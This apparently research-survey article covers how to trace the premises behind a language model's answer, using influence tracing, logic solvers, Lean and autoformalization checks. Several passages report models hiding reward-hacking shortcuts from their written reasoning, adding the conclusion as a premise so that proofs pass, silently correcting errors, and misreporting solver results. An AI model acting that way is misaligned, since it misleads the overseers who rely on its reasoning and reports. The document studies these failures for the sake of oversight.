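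In long conversations with a chatbot that can look things up, the chain from a premise back to its source may run through many messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's chatbot that tells a customer travel insurance will provide a full refund. An ordinary search for influence points to the message just before, which confirms that the booking was cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from the customer's remark about a health problem and from a database record, which the chatbot found using an ID that the customer gave 25 messages earlier.

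Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the search. It picks the three earlier messages that most influenced the claim, then repeats this for each of the three that the chatbot wrote. If a message is the result of a database lookup, it continues from the request that triggered the lookup. It stops at user messages and the system's standing instructions. VeriTrail also works backwards through a chain of texts, but at each step it checks whether a text supports the claim instead of estimating the text's influence.

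Tang and colleagues compared a single search with a repeated one, using Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated influence from the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. "Sources found" is the share of the original sources that the search reached. "Links" combines precision and recall for the connections between messages.

| Conversations | Search | Sources found | Links |
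|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI (banking, travel, insurance and others) | Single | 34.6% | 39.5% |
| ConFETTI (banking, travel, insurance and others) | Repeated | 92.6% | 72.1% |
| TauBench (airline and retail) | Single | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| TauBench (airline and retail) | Repeated | 89.1% | 52.5% |

The repeated search finds nearly all of the original sources, but it gets many of the links wrong on the longer TauBench conversations. A reviewer can expect to find the relevant message in the trace, along with some messages unrelated to the claim.

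It's less clear that the trace shows what caused the claim. Language models wrote the reference answers by working out which messages each claim depended on, and people checked only a sample. Tang and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal causes. In the TauBench results above, Llama was also analysing conversations that GPT-4.1 had written, so each trace is a second model's informed interpretation of the conversation, although the repeated search gained about as much when Llama analysed its own text. Like CAGE, Tokengeist cannot trace a claim to the model's memory.

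### The model's own account

Reading the written reasoning or asking the model where a premise came from is much easier, and sometimes it works. If the reasoning contains the sentence "part-time leave is normally reduced pro rata", the reviewer has found the premise and has a good clue that it came from memory. Finding the premise is harder when the reasoning doesn't mention a rule, because a model can leave out what led to its answer.

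How often this happens depends partly on training. Some evidence comes from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model discussed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the card's analysis of a training run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so could influence it directly. The analysis looked at shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task, such as exploiting a weakness in the grading. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

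In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Training on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The run was small, and it was not part of training any model that Google released. Taking a shortcut is also different from relying on an unsupported premise. But if developers penalised a model for writing "I'm assuming that part-time leave is pro rata", it might similarly learn to make the assumption without stating it.

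Reasoning can also describe a process that didn't take place. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on open models that learned shortcuts during reinforcement learning. When the training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models took shortcuts but wrote reasoning about actually solving the problem. This may be because the penalty favours text that resembles the original model's reasoning, and the original model had tried to solve the problems. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen a plausible solution and had no reason to look further.

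There are also reasons for some confidence. Even in the Google run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts at the start. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that models tend to reason in language people can follow because they first learned from ordinary human writing. But reasoning that is easy to follow can still be incomplete, and the researchers are preparing for the possibility that written reasoning will stop being useful for monitoring models.

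A premise that appears in the written reasoning is worth checking, but if a premise is missing, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Deleting the premise from the text can also help show whether it mattered. If removing "works three days a week" changes the answer from no to yes, Maria's working days affected the answer, even if the reasoning doesn't mention them.

Citations have a similar weakness, because a model may answer from memory and then attach a matching document. Brink and colleagues note that models often invent citations even when the system has retrieved the right documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that citations written by a model are hard to validate, whereas anyone can test whether a passage influenced an answer by deleting the passage and measuring how the answer changes.

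That test will make a passage seem unused if it repeats what the model already knows. Trinh and colleagues mention SelfCite, which uses deletion scores as rewards when training models to cite. Such a reward could teach a model not to cite a good source for a fact it already knew.

A citation can be useful even if it doesn't show what caused the model to state a premise. If the model cites a handbook section for the pro rata rule and the section contains the rule, Maria's manager can rely on the premise even if it came from the model's memory. But the manager can't tell from the citation whether the model will read the section again after the company rewrites it.

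## Translating premises into logic to expose what is missing

When a model leaves the pro rata rule out of its written reasoning, a reader may supply it without noticing. A solver uses only the formulas it receives, so unless one of them connects working days to leave, it will report that the limit doesn't follow. To derive the limit, someone then has to state the missing premise.

This use of solvers grew out of attempts to get better answers. Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, had a model translate a whole problem into logic and left the deduction to a solver. Canoğlu and Qara (2026) point out in *Prove What You Can* that a single bad clause could make the entire translation useless. Many later systems check a model's reasoning one step at a time, which suits tracing better because a failed check points to a particular step.

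### How a solver tests a conclusion

A solver tests whether premises Γ entail a conclusion c by searching for a situation in which all the premises are true and c is false. Such a situation is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, c follows. The solver can also test whether the premises rule c out, by searching for a situation in which the premises and c are all true.

| Can Γ and c be true together? | Can Γ be true and c false? | Result |
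|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Γ entails c |
| No | Yes | Γ contradicts c |
| Yes | Yes | Γ leaves c open |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

In Maria's case, the result depends on how someone translates "up to five days". If the formula gives every employee with a year's service the right to carry over five days, it contradicts a three-day limit. If it treats five days as a starting figure that other rules may lower, it neither implies nor rules out a three-day limit. The policy doesn't entail the model's "no" on either reading.

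The last row of the table needs care because contradictory premises entail every claim. No situation makes them all true, so there is never a counterexample. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a claim as entailed only if the premises are also consistent.

### Checking written reasoning with VeriCoT

*VeriCoT* goes through a model's written reasoning in order and keeps a list of the formulas it has accepted so far. It treats each step as follows:

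1. A model translates the step into a formula. If it lacks a symbol it needs, such as one for a person's age, it declares a new one and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the system reports the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas contradict the step. If they do, the system reports a contradiction.
3. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas entail the step. If they do, the step needs no new premises.
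4. If the formulas leave the step open, a model suggests premises that would support it, taken either from the supplied context or from common sense. The system discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and asks the solver whether the rest make the step follow. If they don't, it reports the step as ungrounded.
5. A judge model can then assess the premises. It checks whether the source text supports those labelled as context. For those labelled as common sense, it only has to find them acceptable, given the context and the step.

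The reasoning passes if every step passes. In the paper's main example, a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023.

| Step | Formula | Premise the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same formula | Question |
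| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | The same rule with age(x, 2023) < 21 | Document |
| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | None | |

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", and → "if … then". The third step says "18 or under" where the document says "under 21", but it follows from the document because anyone 18 or under is also under 21.

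The paper also says that if the model had written "at most 15" in the second step, the system would have reported a contradiction. With these formulas, it wouldn't. The common-sense premise gives

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18,

which is only an upper limit. An age of 12 satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15", so the premises leave the wrong step open. A contradiction would require a lower limit too, such as

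∀x, y: age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1,

which makes Charlie at least 17.

The system would then look for premises to support "at most 15" instead of stopping at a contradiction. It should find none and report the step as ungrounded. But the model could suggest the false premise that nobody born in 2005 is over 15 in 2023. Only the judge could reject this premise, because it is consistent with everything accepted so far and makes the step follow.

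Something similar happened in one of the paper's real examples, a puzzle about animals. The model correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, but it also claimed that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. According to the text, the rabbit eats the dog. The system reported the claim as ungrounded, not contradictory, because no earlier step had needed the fact about the rabbit, so it wasn't among the accepted formulas. A claim can therefore be reported as ungrounded even when the text contradicts it. The system caught the invented premise even though the final answer was right.

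### What a pass or a failure tells a user

The developers tested the system on three sets of questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Answers correct overall | Correct when reasoning passed | Correct when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
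| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the artificial problems, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. It is much weaker evidence in biomedicine and tax law. The eight-point gap in tax law is based on only about 56 passing answers, so it could be due to chance.

Out of 100 tax questions, the reasoning would pass on about 15, and two of those answers would be wrong. It would fail on about 85, though 67 of those answers would be correct. So a failure usually means that the system could not reconstruct the argument for a correct answer. A firm that reviewed only the failures would still have to read most of the answers and would miss two mistakes.

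Pass rates are low partly because one failed step fails the whole chain. If each of six steps had an independent 80% chance of passing, only 26% of chains would pass. Newer models also write better formulas. Ganguly and colleagues trained a small model to write and correct solver programs, which raised its accuracy across 37 sets of questions from 85.6% to 97.0%.

Nearly every pass in *VeriCoT* depended on premises the system had added. With that step turned off, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Many of the added premises restate facts from the text, and the judge model found that the text supported 87% to 96% of those labelled as context. It accepted 93.0% of the common-sense premises in biomedicine and 90.5% on the artificial problems, but only 83.9% in tax law. It rated about a fifth of them unnecessary. These are a model's ratings, so they don't show how many a lawyer would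 accept.

### Newer systems

Solvers handle vague or everyday statements poorly. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends logical and mathematical claims to a solver, and common-sense or vague ones to a panel of judge models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, this raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 14.2% to 30.5%. When every claim went to the solver, accuracy fell to 15.2%.

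VERGE also has a status, "possible", for claims that the premises neither prove nor rule out, which would fit the claim that Charlie is at most 15. A possible claim scores 0.7, one that the judges support scores 0.9, and an entailed one scores 1. The system averages the scores, subtracts a penalty if they vary, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.75 and the claims don't conflict. An answer with four entailed claims and one possible claim scores 0.82, which is above the threshold, so a reviewer looking for unsupported premises should read the status of each claim rather than rely on the total.

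Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *LogicTrack* that VeriCoT checks reasoning only once it is complete, when a user may already have acted on it. In their system, the model states the context, implicit assumptions and conclusion of each step as it reasons. If a step fails the check, the model rewrites it before continuing. On the tax-law questions, this cut GPT-4o mini's share of unverified steps from 32.6% to 10.8% and raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 73.2%. With Gemini 2.5, the share of unverified steps rose from 55.0% to 68.4%, and accuracy hardly changed.

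Canoğlu and Qara have the model cite the statements each step relies on, and give the solver only those statements. With five recent models, 93% of steps passed, though the test problems were logic exercises that need little outside knowledge. Steps that applied a single if-then rule failed 2.8% of the time, compared with 21.5% to 28.7% for steps that combined several inferences or asserted a paraphrase. This is another reason to split reasoning into small steps before checking it.

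A solver can also guide the search for a missing premise. In *Safin-1.5* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), the solver reports which parts of a proof it can't complete, and a model judges whether a proposed link in meaning would fill the gap. In Maria's case, the missing link would be between working three days a week and having a limit of three days. Asking the policy's owner whether that link holds is much more useful than asking whether the answer looks right.

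### Finding the premises a conclusion needs

A solver can also report which premises it used. The user labels each premise, adds the denial of the conclusion, and asks for an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of these statements that can't all be true together. If the premises are consistent, the core must include the denial, and the other statements in it entail the conclusion.

Here is Maria's case in SMT-LIB, the language VeriCoT and VERGE use for their solver. The encoding treats the policy's five days as a starting figure that the pro rata rule can lower.

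```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const service Int)  ; months of service
(declare-const base Int)     ; limit before any reduction
(declare-const days Int)     ; working days per week
(declare-const wanted Int)   ; days she wants to carry over
(declare-const limit Int)    ; Maria's limit
(assert (! (= service 21)                  :named months))
(assert (! (=> (>= service 12) (= base 5)) :named policy))
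(assert (! (= days 3)                      :named part_time))
(assert (! (= wanted 4)                    :named request))
(assert (! (= (* 5 limit) (* base days))   :named pro_rata))
(assert (! (not (= limit 3))               :named denial))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver returns "unsat", meaning that the statements can't all be true. The core contains `months`, `policy`, `part_time`, `pro_rata` and `denial`, but not `request`, because the number of days Maria wants doesn't affect her limit. Without the pro rata line, the solver returns "sat" and can give a counterexample, such as a limit of five days.

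Solvers sometimes include premises that a proof doesn't need. A program can remove them by deleting one premise at a time and testing again, until deleting any remaining premise would break the proof. The remaining premises are a minimal set, in the sense that Mukherjee and colleagues use for a step's premises. There may be several minimal sets, and this one may not be the smallest, so a reviewer should ask for all of them before reversing a decision.

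The same technique can explain conflicts. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a system that gives the model a minimal set of conflicting statements when its translation contradicts itself. VERGE instead looks for a small set of statements whose removal would resolve the conflict. This seems to help the model correct its answer, since GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on logic problems from a law school admission test fell from 91.7% to 83.0% without it.

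This makes tracing exact within the formulas. If a label is in every minimal set, the conclusion depends on that premise, and the reviewer can look up the sentence behind it. But the translation of that sentence can still be wrong, and so can the source that a model has assigned to it. In the VERUS-LM system, for example, the model is instructed to add implicit and common-sense knowledge while it translates the text, so the pro rata rule could end up among the company's own rules.

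### A justification built afterwards

When VeriCoT looks for a premise P to support a step F, it needs one that satisfies

Γ ∪ {P} ⊨ F, with Γ ∪ {P} consistent.

Many premises can meet this condition. F itself does, unless the accepted formulas contradict the step. The solver therefore does little to restrict what the system may add, so any restriction depends almost entirely on the label and the judge.

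One of the paper's tax-law examples shows how this can happen. The text says only that a certain section applies to agricultural labour, and the question is whether it applies to Alice's employment of Bob, a farm worker. One step states that the section covers anyone who does such work. To support it, the system adds a premise with an identical formula and labels it common sense. The premise is harmless here because the text practically says the same thing, but it is a rule about a particular law, which nobody could know from common sense.

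The pro rata rule could pass in the same way without any such text behind it. Suppose the model writes only that Maria works three days a week, so her limit is three days. The accepted formulas don't settle this, so the system prompts a model for premises, and the model suggests that employers reduce part-timers' leave in proportion to their working days. If the policy's five days are a starting figure, nothing contradicts the rule. The judge only has to consider the rule acceptable, as many people would, even if it isn't in the policy, and Maria's "no" then passes. The system has at least made the rule visible, so a manager who reads the list of common-sense premises can strike it out.

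Repairing the reasoning after a failure adds to the problem. When the developers gave the model the solver's feedback and asked it to revise, pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on the artificial problems and rose by just 0.6 and 1.4 points on the others. The revisions mostly made the reasoning verifiable by the system and did little to improve the answers. In the example about Alice and Bob, the original reasoning included a sentence saying that there might be jurisdictional issues and that the text didn't mention geographical limits. The system couldn't translate "might", so the model removed the sentence. The revised reasoning passed, but it no longer included the only warning about what the text left out.

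Another revision hid a conflict. The question was whether certain channels in cell membranes could deliver drugs. According to the text, these channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), but a common-sense premise put the drug molecules above that limit, so the system reported a contradiction. The model's revised argument relied on one type of channel that the text describes as letting large molecules through. Under the new formulas, large molecules still weighed more than 1,000 daltons and nothing that heavy could pass. The formulas are therefore consistent only if no large molecules exist. Because no formula stated that any exist, the solver found no contradiction.

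A translator can also turn an invalid step into a true formal statement without flagging the change. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction".

A premise that the system adds shows what would justify a step, but not what the model relied on. Canoğlu and Qara say they don't assume the steps they validate explain the model's internal reasoning. Hu and colleagues come closer to showing what the model relied on by having it state its assumptions as it reasons, but it may still state whichever assumption will pass the check, whether or not it used that assumption.

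The pro rata rule and a limit of one working week both give Maria three days. To test which one the model used, a reviewer can change the policy's limit from five days to ten and ask again. The pro rata rule would then give six days, while the one-week limit would still give three.

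## Checking that the logical translation says what the text says

A solver can show which formulas lead to Maria's three-day limit, but someone still has to check that those formulas mean the same as the policy. This is also true of Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which people and models write out premises, a conclusion and a proof. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the premises, but it takes the premises themselves as given. It accepts this file:

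```
axiom Person : Type
axiom maria : Person
axiom LimitIsThreeDays : Person → Prop
axiom rule : LimitIsThreeDays maria
theorem answer : LimitIsThreeDays maria := rule
```

The fourth line adds the conclusion as a premise (an "axiom" in Lean), so the proof in the last line is valid but worthless. Lean has no access to the policy, so it can't detect that the policy doesn't contain this premise.

### Types of translation error

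Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, classify the ways a translation can go wrong. They started from two existing lists of mistakes in translating single sentences, one of them based on 604,000 wrong translations by students. They then added the errors that can arise with a whole set of premises. Here is how the main types would look for the rule that staff with a year's service may carry over leave (¬ means "not"):

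| Error | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | ∀x: (Year(x) → Carry(x)) | Anyone with a year's service may carry over leave |
| Wrong connective | ∀x: (Year(x) ∧ Carry(x)) | Everyone has a year's service and may carry over leave |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x: (Year(x) → Carry(x)) | At least one person lacks a year's service or may carry over leave |
| Wrong scope | (∀x: Year(x)) → (∀x: Carry(x)) | If everyone has a year's service, everyone may carry over leave |
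| Wrong direction | ∀x: (Carry(x) → Year(x)) | Only people with a year's service may carry over leave |
| Wrong negation | ∀x: (Year(x) → ¬Carry(x)) | Nobody with a year's service may carry over leave |
| Dropped condition | ∀x: Carry(x) | Everyone may carry over leave |
| Dropped premise | None | The rule is missing |
| Added premise | ∀x: (PartTime(x) → Reduced(x)) | All part-timers have a reduced limit |
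| Conclusion as premise | limit(maria) = 3 | Maria's limit is three days |
| Induced contradiction | Carry(maria), ¬Carry(maria) | Maria may and may not carry over leave, so everything follows |

A model can also pick the wrong predicate or person, or swap the order, as in Manages(b, a) for Manages(a, b).

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. The formula with the wrong quantifier is too weak to derive Maria's entitlement from, so the proof fails and someone may look into it. The formula with the wrong connective implies that every new employee has a year's service, so a proof that a newcomer may carry over leave succeeds. Kim and colleagues call an error "formalization gaming" if it lets a proof succeed that would fail under a faithful translation. The definition depends only on the outcome, so the model need not have intended the error.

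### Translating and proving in one pass or two

To find out how often this happens, Kim and colleagues gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, three times each. In the one-pass version, a model wrote the formulas and the proof together. If Lean rejected the result, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

They also tried to provoke gaming. In one condition, they told the model to prove the conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false, with the option of reporting failure. A faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs, unless the premises contradict each other. In another condition, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

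Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the one-pass outputs, depending on the model and condition. But the models usually reported failure when the answer they had to prove was wrong. When they could choose the answer themselves, their definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. A judge model examined 124 wrong answers that had valid proofs and found the translation faithful in 95. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16% to 35%, though the counts were only 12 and 17.

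For a few problems, models proved both "true" and "false". In FOLIO, the larger of the two problem collections, this happened mostly because the problems themselves were faulty. One set of premises stated that James works in the lab and also that he doesn't. With the faulty problems removed, models proved both answers for at most 4 of about 200 problems in any condition.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in one pass, but their checks could miss some errors. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge didn't flag the error. A wrong translation can also lead to the right answer, and then people have little reason to check it.

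In the two-stage version, the model first wrote only the formulas. In the second stage, it received these formulas with the original text and an instruction to add a proof without changing the premises. GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 cases, which is about 12% of its 909 attempts. Two cases came from faulty problems, and the judge sorted the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
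| World knowledge that the text did not state | 17 |
| An invented statement | 13 |
| A premise that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Another mistranslation | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

The pro rata rule would count as world knowledge. These additions seem to be a last resort after failed proofs. On most of the problems where GPT-5 added a premise, it did so in some runs but not in others, and the runs with an addition took more attempts (2.06 on average, compared with 1.31). The experiment may have encouraged the additions, because the second stage could not send a poor translation back to the first.

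A program can find such additions by comparing the premises before and after the second stage. This comparison found only two cases in which DeepSeek-R1 altered the premises. The model's errors were already in the first translation.

In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at the Games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as a premise. It still answered "uncertain" because it had identified the added premise as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics" from the start, and its reasoning included the remark that this would make the proof trivial. It answered "true", which was correct. Neither comparing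 the stages nor the judge caught the mistranslation.

### When the translator corrects a mistake

A translation used to check someone's reasoning has to preserve the mistakes too. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LeanSide* with a system that checks linear algebra proofs students write in ordinary language. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and shows the student in ordinary language what it checked.

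In 23 study sessions, students wrote 1,038 correct steps and 117 incorrect ones. Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of the correct steps (2%) and 22 of the incorrect ones (19%). The average over all steps, about 3%, understates the error rate for incorrect steps, where students most needed a check.

In 12 cases, the compiler loop repaired the student's mistake. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't express such a claim, so it returned an error, and the model revised the formula until Lean accepted it, even though the model had instructions to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong. Other unfaithful translations turned a vague step into a stronger claim than the student had made.

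Mistakes that were translated faithfully, by contrast, almost never passed. The one exception was a step the system didn't check because it had classed the step as repeating a known fact. So most of the risk of passing a wrong step came from the translation. One precaution is to let the loop fix syntax but make it report any change to the content of a claim.

*FaithformBench* measures the problem on a larger scale, using 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had found to be correct. A model altered each step to make it wrong, and the benchmark's developers had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. A prover then tried to prove or refute every translation. The overall score is

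U = ½R + ½P + F,

where R is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted, P is the share of wrong steps whose translation it proved, and F is the share of all steps for which the system produced no usable formula. P measures silent correction.

The four specialised translators, small models trained for this task, all had high rates of silent correction. Goedel had the highest rate of the four, but also the best overall score because it rarely failed on correct steps. The four general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7) had lower rates than the specialised ones. This suggests that training a translator to produce provable statements can also lead it to correct errors in its input.

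Silent correction can be hard to see in the formula. In one example, a translator called Kimina turned a false claim into a true formula by declaring x a natural number. The claim assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so any conclusion followed. When translating the original, correct version of the step, Kimina had declared x a real number.

The score is only a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because the prover sometimes neither proves nor disproves a statement, and a translation can change a statement's meaning without changing whether it is true. For example, a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

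Kim and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, and their one-pass version let a model report failure, so their results don't necessarily conflict with these. In all three studies, unfaithful translations appeared where a faithful one would have failed a check. That would explain why GPT-5 added premises after failed proofs and why LeanSide repaired formulas that Lean rejected.

### Contracts rely on what they leave out

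Legal text is also difficult because even good readers rely on assumptions that a faithful translation would omit. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the original labels recorded whether the statement followed from the clause on an ordinary legal reading. Under strict entailment, 89 statements originally labelled as following from the clause or contradicting it became neutral.

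For instance, one clause allows a company to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might well conclude that this rules out any purpose not stated in the agreement, which follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators with the same instructions agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed or was neutral.

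Wang and colleagues then had five models translate the examples into logic and write out any assumptions from the legal context. Some of the assumptions had no basis in the text. One clause only required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and obligations that outlast the agreement.

Checking the formulas would also miss cases where a model misreports the solver's result. The researchers asked each model to classify the examples by running a solver on its formulas, and also ran the solver themselves. The models sometimes classified a statement as following from or contradicting the clause when the solver returned "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though excluding invalid inputs lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Reviewers should therefore look at the solver's own output,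 since a model may have reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's.

### What each remedy compares

Checking a translation requires comparing it with something, and the remedies differ mainly in whether that comparison includes the original sentence.

| Remedy | What it compares | Where the original sentence comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing stages | Premises before and after the proof | Nowhere |
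| Translating back and forth | A formula and a second formula made from its description | Only in making the first formula |
| Deriving readings by grammar | A formula and the readings of the sentence | In the comparison itself |
| Sampling several translations | The answers that different translations give | In making each translation |

Comparing stages is exact and takes little work, so anyone who separates translation from proof should do it. The other three methods are attempts to check the first translation as well.

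### Translating back and forth

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested the second remedy on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model translates a rule x into a formula y. In a separate call, it describes y in ordinary language, and in a third it translates that description into a new formula y′:

y = T₁(x), x′ = T₂(y), y′ = T₃(x′).

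A solver checks whether y and y′ are equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same situations. All three steps use a fixed vocabulary for the field, so that the formulas don't differ merely because the model used a different name.

If the formulas differ, a model looks for the first step that lost some of the meaning. The system redoes that step and the later ones, and repeats the process up to three times. For GPT-5.2, the researchers also tried having Claude Opus 4.6 find the faulty step:

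| Rules | Translator | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | Same |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | Same |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 did worse on its own because it nearly always picked the first translation as the faulty step. Its instructions were to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked it to consider all the steps together, it picked the first translation in 9% of traffic cases instead of 84%.

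Combining the equations shows what the method can't detect. Since y′ = T₃(T₂(y)), the original rule x has no effect once the first formula exists. The check tests only whether the model can describe y and translate the description back, which leaves four cases:

| First translation | Way back and second translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accurate | Pass |
| Wrong | Accurate | Pass |
| Right | Inaccurate | Usually a failure |
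| Wrong | Inaccurate | Usually a failure |

The first column does not affect the result. Suppose a model translates Maria's policy as "limit = working days per week". An accurate description of that formula would be "staff with a year's service may carry over one day for each day they work per week". Translating that sentence gives the same formula, so the pro rata rule passes the check. The better a model is at describing formulas and translating the descriptions back, the more reliably an error in the first translation passes.

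Passing can still be some evidence that the first translation is right, because sentences that are hard to translate once are probably hard to translate again. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss errors, for example when the first translation drops a condition and the second therefore lacks it too. So they added a comparison with the original, in which a small language model judges whether the rule x and the description x′ entail each other. They count a rule as having drifted if the two appear unrelated or contradictory.

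After repair, rules that failed the equivalence check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. But the repair loop stops once the two formulas agree, so it mostly produces agreement and did little to correct meaning, as measured by drift. Across both sets of rules, with each model finding its own faulty steps, the number of equivalent pairs rose from 258 to 378 out of 453, while the number of drifted rules fell only from 86 to 80. Of those 80, 57 passed the check.

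The drift measure is also poorly suited to finding an added condition. The small model has separate categories for descriptions that are stricter or looser than the original, and a pro rata clause would probably fall into one of these, but neither counts as drift. The researchers left them out because legal descriptions written from correct formulas tend to be wordy, and the model often misclassifies them as stricter.

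One of the researchers also compared 25 rules directly with their first formulas, without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 formulas that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The sample is small, but the results fit the table of four cases, because a failure often means that the error occurred in translating back from the formula.

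After every repair method had been tried, 26 rules still failed. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or a threshold that depended on something else. Exceptions, which are common in leave policies, were difficult because the description could turn "this duty does not apply if" into a positive rule, which the next translation then reversed.

LeanSide shows the description to the student who wrote the sentence, so the student can compare it with the original. Its second translator is given only the Lean output, so it can't copy the student's wording and hide a difference. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful steps, and on 11 occasions they found their own mistake because the system had corrected it. They tended to overlook an unfaithful step when the system had marked it green for "verified".

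### Deriving the readings from grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares a model's formula with formulas derived from the sentence without a language model. First, a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand produces the possible analyses of the sentence. A program with fixed rules then turns each analysis into one or more formulas, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

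"Every student read a book", for example, has two readings:

∀y: (Student(y) → ∃x: (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x: (Book(x) ∧ ∀y: (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

In the first reading, each student may have read a different book, and in the second, they all read the same one. The system certifies a formula that matches either reading. It rejects a formula only if a complete search finds no match. If the search is incomplete or the grammar's output contains something the program can't translate, it usually abstains.

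Clark and Katz tested this on correct formulas and on copies with one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication or a missing condition. They also tested versions of other methods, run on three small models. The table shows the share of correct formulas each method accepted, then the share of wrong ones it rejected. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA consist of short, artificial sentences. LongFaithCheck has longer sentences, which Clark and Katz wrote to be difficult.

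| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Best single judge model | 80.1% / 97.8% | 94.6% / 98.4% | 98.8% / 49.9% |
| Translating back and forth | 90.3% / 22.0% | 94.2% / 16.0% | 0.9% / 98.8% |

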